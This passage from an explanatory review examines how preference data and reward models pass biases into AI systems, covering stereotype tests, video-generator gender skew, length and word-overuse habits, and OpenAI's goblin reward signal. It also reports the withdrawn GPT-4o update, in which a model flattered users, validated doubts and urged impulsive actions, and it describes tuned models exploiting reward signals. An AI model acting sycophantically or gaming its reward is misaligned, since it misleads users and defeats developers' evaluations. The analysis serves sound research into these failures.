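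A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. Four of the five strong models preferred a stereotypical but relevant sentence to an unrelated one in 87% to 95% of pairs, as a model that uses context should. InternLM2-7B, which had looked best at avoiding stereotypes, chose the unrelated sentence 56% of the time. But its apparent fairness depended on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, it chose the unrelated sentence only about 13% of the time, and its choices against stereotypes fell from 59% to 45%.

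### Results that come from the question format

The same problem affected some scores for ethical reasoning. In one test, the prompt was "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", but the two candidate answers were descriptions of situations, which are not sensible replies to a yes-or-no question. The five strong models picked the more pleasant situation 42% to 59% of the time, close to chance. When the prompt was instead a request for a description of a pleasant situation, they picked it 69% to 79% of the time.

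A second fault in a test of everyday morality was that about half of its pairs joined unrelated texts. On matched short examples, the model INF-ORM-70B scored 39% with the original prompt and 99.6% with one that asked for a morally acceptable action. The model could evidently tell the examples apart, so the low score came from the prompt format. Longer stories from Reddit remained difficult with either prompt.

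Adding an instruction changed 13% to 23% of the individual choices between stereotypes and their opposites on StereoSet. But the preferences on gender, profession and race kept their direction wherever they differed from zero, so those findings are fairly robust for the five strong models.

Results on WinoGender are less stable. This test compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a technician. Skywork-8B chose the female version 27% of the time, and 39% with an added instruction. Scoring identical sentences in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of the models' choices, because the scores were so close. ArmoRM-8B was almost exactly neutral on WinoGender but favored gender stereotypes on StereoSet more than any of the other four models. A pronoun test measures whether a model favors men or women overall, so a model that favors male surgeons and female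 nurses equally could pass it.

### Separating the data from the starting model

Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not gender and profession stereotypes. Their results show that many reward models favor gender stereotypes, but we can't tell what the preference data changed without knowing how the starting models would have ranked the same sentences.

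Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B both started from Llama 3.1 models, and INF-ORM-70B trained on a version of Skywork's comparisons with added labels for how much better the preferred answer was. On StereoSet, the two are biased in the same direction on all four types of stereotype, which could be due to the shared data or the shared model family. On WinoGender, Skywork-8B strongly favors male versions and INF-ORM-70B has no clear preference, so something else must also matter, such as model size, the added labels or chance in training.

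A crossed experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would train reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model of similar size, using two preference datasets separately and repeating each run with several random seeds. If both Llama-based reward models favored gender stereotypes and neither Gemma-based one did, the starting model would be the likely source. If instead both reward models trained on one dataset favored stereotypes and neither trained on the other did, researchers could swap the genders in half of the first dataset's relevant pairs, keep the labels, and retrain. A drop in the preference for stereotypes would be direct evidence that those pairs had caused the preference.

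## Biases observed in fine-tuned and deployed models

Fine-tuning may enlarge a reward model's bias, shrink it or add other biases. To learn how much of the reward model's bias reaches users, researchers therefore have to test the fine-tuned model as well as the reward model, and ideally measure bias in the preference data too. The most complete attempt so far was on video generators, not chatbots.

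### From image preferences to video generators

Developers often tune text-to-video generators with reward models trained on people's choices between still images. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) measured gender and ethnic bias in the human choices, the reward models, and videos made before and after tuning. The video prompts described "a person" doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, without specifying gender. Some prompts also named one of seven ethnic groups. Three AI models labeled the gender and ethnicity of the main character in each video. In a check of 400 videos, their combined labels matched the majority human label 99% of the time for gender and 83% for ethnicity.

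The human choices came from two public datasets, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. When one image showed a man and the other a woman, raters in HPDv2 favored men for 18 of 26 activities, while raters in Pick-a-Pic favored women for 11 of 18. Both results are weak evidence of a preference. If the favored gender for each activity were random, a result as uneven as HPDv2's would occur about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about half the time. An activity where raters split 51–49 also counts the same as one where they split 90–10.

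All three public reward models in the study started from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption. Cai and colleagues gave each one gender-neutral captions with images of men and women, then subtracted the average score for women from the average for men and expressed the gap in standard deviations. CLIP had a gap of −0.07, a very slight lean toward women. They then tuned the same video generator with each reward model, and with two more they had trained on artificial labels. Before tuning, about 90% of the generator's videos showed a man.

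| Reward model | Preference data | Score gap in favor of men | Videos showing a man after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unpublished | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | −0.12 | 69% |
| Artificial | Man always preferred | +1.53 | 98% |
| Artificial | Woman always preferred | −0.74 | 65% |

With HPSv2.0, the bias toward men appears at every stage. It is mild and uncertain in the raters' choices, strong in the reward model, and large enough to make an already biased generator more biased.

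The results for HPSv2.1 and PickScore are harder to explain. Their gender gaps did not differ significantly from CLIP's, yet tuning with them cut the share of men by 20 to 30 percentage points. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the two models' lean toward women. But tuning with HPSv2.1, which had a gap of −0.10, moved the log odds of seeing a man about twice as far as tuning with HPSv2.0, which had a gap of +0.60. This may be because the test images came from a different generator, and the covariance theorem implies that the effect of tuning depends on how the reward varies across the tuned generator's own outputs. The study did not include tuning with plain CLIP, which would have been a useful control.

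The two artificial reward models provide the best causal evidence. Both learned from the same 2.94 million image pairs, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity. One model's labels always favored the man, and the other's always favored the woman. Switching from the first set of labels to the second reduced the share of videos showing men from 98% to 65%, so preference labels can control the direction in which a generator's gender balance shifts. Men remained the majority, though, even when every label favored women.

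The results for ethnicity look different. White people appeared in 43% of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40% of those in Pick-a-Pic, but these figures depend on how often each group appeared among the candidates, so they don't show that raters preferred White people. The reward models scored the seven groups almost evenly, and HPSv2.0 was less favorable to images of White people than CLIP was. The published scores imply that, when the prompt named no ethnicity, about 89% of the generator's videos showed a White person before tuning, compared with 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore.

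Cai and colleagues report that the first two reduced the overrepresentation of White people. However, their scores seem to compare the White share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared. The number of groups fell from four to two, so the measure improved partly because other groups no longer appeared. Most of the ethnic skew existed before tuning and remained afterward.

The study also compared two public generators with their tuned versions. Tuning ModelScope with HPSv2.0 raised the share of men from 74% to 76%, which could be chance. Tuning VideoCrafter2 with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models raised it from 88% to 92%, although HPSv2.1 alone had sharply lowered it in the controlled experiment. A developer therefore could not have predicted the result from HPSv2.1's gender gap. Cai and colleagues suspect that the male skew in the starting generators came from the underlying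 image models. It did not come from the video training data, where women slightly outnumbered men in the relevant clips.

### Length, dialect and country in language models

Length was the first bias that researchers traced in detail from preference data to tuned language model policies. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that most of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. They also trained policies with a reward based only on length, which reproduced most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Some of the apparent benefit of human feedback may therefore have come from longer answers, at least in the three settings they studied.

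Developers now check for these biases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot in production, compares length, formatting and emoji use in chosen and rejected answers, then checks the same features in the model's output after each stage of training. Such checks can catch a known bias, but correcting it can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate, so developers should track several features at once.

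Preference tuning can also help some people more than others. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after tuning. Tuning created disparities between English dialects and in how much the models reflected opinions from different countries, but it improved performance in several languages. As with the reward model trained on OffsetBias, the gap between dialects can widen without anyone being worse off, but a developer who reports only the average will miss that gap.

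In the later PRISM-X experiment, however, participants from many countries rated a model tuned on everyone's pooled preferences above the untuned one. But these ratings measure satisfaction, and a model can satisfy people while representing their country's opinions poorly.

### Overused words

The word "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts on PubMed in 2020, and 14.38 times per million in 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had similarly become more common and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The words were not unusually common in Wikipedia, news text or other likely training data. A small corpus of English from around the world did not support some commentators' suggestion that raters brought the words from Nigerian English.

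Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue about 9,900 scientific abstracts. The base version used the verb "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the version with further training used it 124.9 times. The further training included both supervised fine-tuning on example answers and DPO on preference data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

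Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text with the words that the tuned Llama favored. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers whom AI companies often hire. Participants saw pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with more of these words than the other, and chose one from each pair. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 choices, participants picked the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

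If that preference is real, the fitted score gap is only about 0.10, but at β = 20 the exact solution would make the favored version about seven times as likely as the other. A preference too small for raters to notice could therefore become obvious in the model's outputs.

The main statistical test overstates the evidence for the preference because it treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 choices and all the choices concerned the same 30 pairs. A second analysis that allowed for differences between people and between pairs also estimated 52.4%, but with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split remains plausible. In the pairs where the favored version contained "nuanced", one of the words whose use tuning had increased most, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Some of them may by then have learned to associate the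 word with AI.

Other evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning matters more than preference tuning. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. When asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh also tested open models at intermediate stages of three training pipelines. Supervised fine-tuning moved their answers furthest toward the common choice, and later stages, including preference tuning, changed little. A one-word answer is a much narrower test than an abstract, so preference tuning could still influence longer writing.

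Open models may also lack the behavior that researchers want to explain. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines a Mandarin construction that commercial models used 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human text. Ten of the 12 open models in the study used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. Studying those ten at each stage of training would reveal little about why the commercial models overuse it.

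The habits seem to cross languages. In the English part of *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), a model used "emphasize" 5,180 times where human writers used it 16 times. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which summarizes that work, a verb with a similar meaning was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Models may have learned the preference mostly from English feedback and carried it into other languages, but nobody has tested this by changing the feedback.

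### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published within days, describes the training in more detail. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory (the information ChatGPT keeps about a user). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes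 the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example shows how a new signal can have this effect while the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, and the click signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has 75% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.25. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. When the base policy gives both answers equally often and β = 10, the exact solution gives the correction 12 times as often as the flattering answer at the first weighting, but gives the flattering answer seven times as often as the correction at the second. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

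OpenAI's testing missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to finding a bias in that feedback. Casper and colleagues had warned about this circularity two years earlier.

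Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing more heavily, and planned to let users opt in to early testing.

This episode is good evidence that a company can release a more sycophantic model while its usual measures improve, but much weaker evidence about how much of the change came from clicks. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each of the changes may have contributed. The strongest test would be to train the same update without the click signal and compare the two models. OpenAI published no such comparison, and outsiders cannot run it because the feedback data and training setup are private.

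### What clicks record

A thumbs-up usually rates a single answer, so unlike a comparison, it does not show whether the user would have preferred another. It also records the user's reaction at that moment, so someone who follows bad but encouraging advice may have approved of it long before finding out that it was bad.

Most importantly, users decide whether to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and any difference in how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users click would distort the result. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people receive a flattering answer and 700 of them dislike it. If 10% of the 300 who like it click thumbs-up and 2% of the others click thumbs-down, OpenAI would see 30 positive clicks and 14 negative ones, which is 68% approval for an answer that 70% of people disliked.

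More clicks would not fix this. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, spread across many cultures, a far more varied pool of potential raters than any paid workforce, but that variety does not help if the people who click have different preferences from those who don't. To correct for this, a company could ask a random sample of users for their opinion and follow up with those who do not respond. It could also ask again after a few weeks, once users have had time to find out whether the advice was good.

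### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides clearer evidence about a particular reward signal. It describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later investigation found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. Within the Nerdy responses, mentions rose by 3,881% between December and March, according to OpenAI figures reported by Northeastern Global News (2026).

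OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing either word higher. This comparison is more informative than the general account of GPT-4o because it isolates one signal and holds the task constant. The answers could still have differed in other ways, such as how playful they were.

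OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality shows that rewarding a broad style can favor an accidental feature of it, in this case mentions of goblins and other creatures. Fine-tuning can also spread the habit beyond the rewarded prompts. OpenAI applied the reward only to prompts with the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI does not say that the reward signal came from human raters, so this is not evidence that people prefer responses that mention goblins.

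The habit also continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI suspects a loop in which a reward makes a phrase more common, the model's answers become examples for supervised training, and that training makes the phrase even more common.

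Such a loop makes studies that compare training stages harder to interpret. Parikh found that models acquire their shared word choices mainly during supervised fine-tuning, but the example answers used in that stage may come from older models that were already trained on preference data. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through the base, supervised and DPO stages of open models, has the same problem. To find where a behavior began, researchers would need to know which models wrote the examples and how those models were trained.
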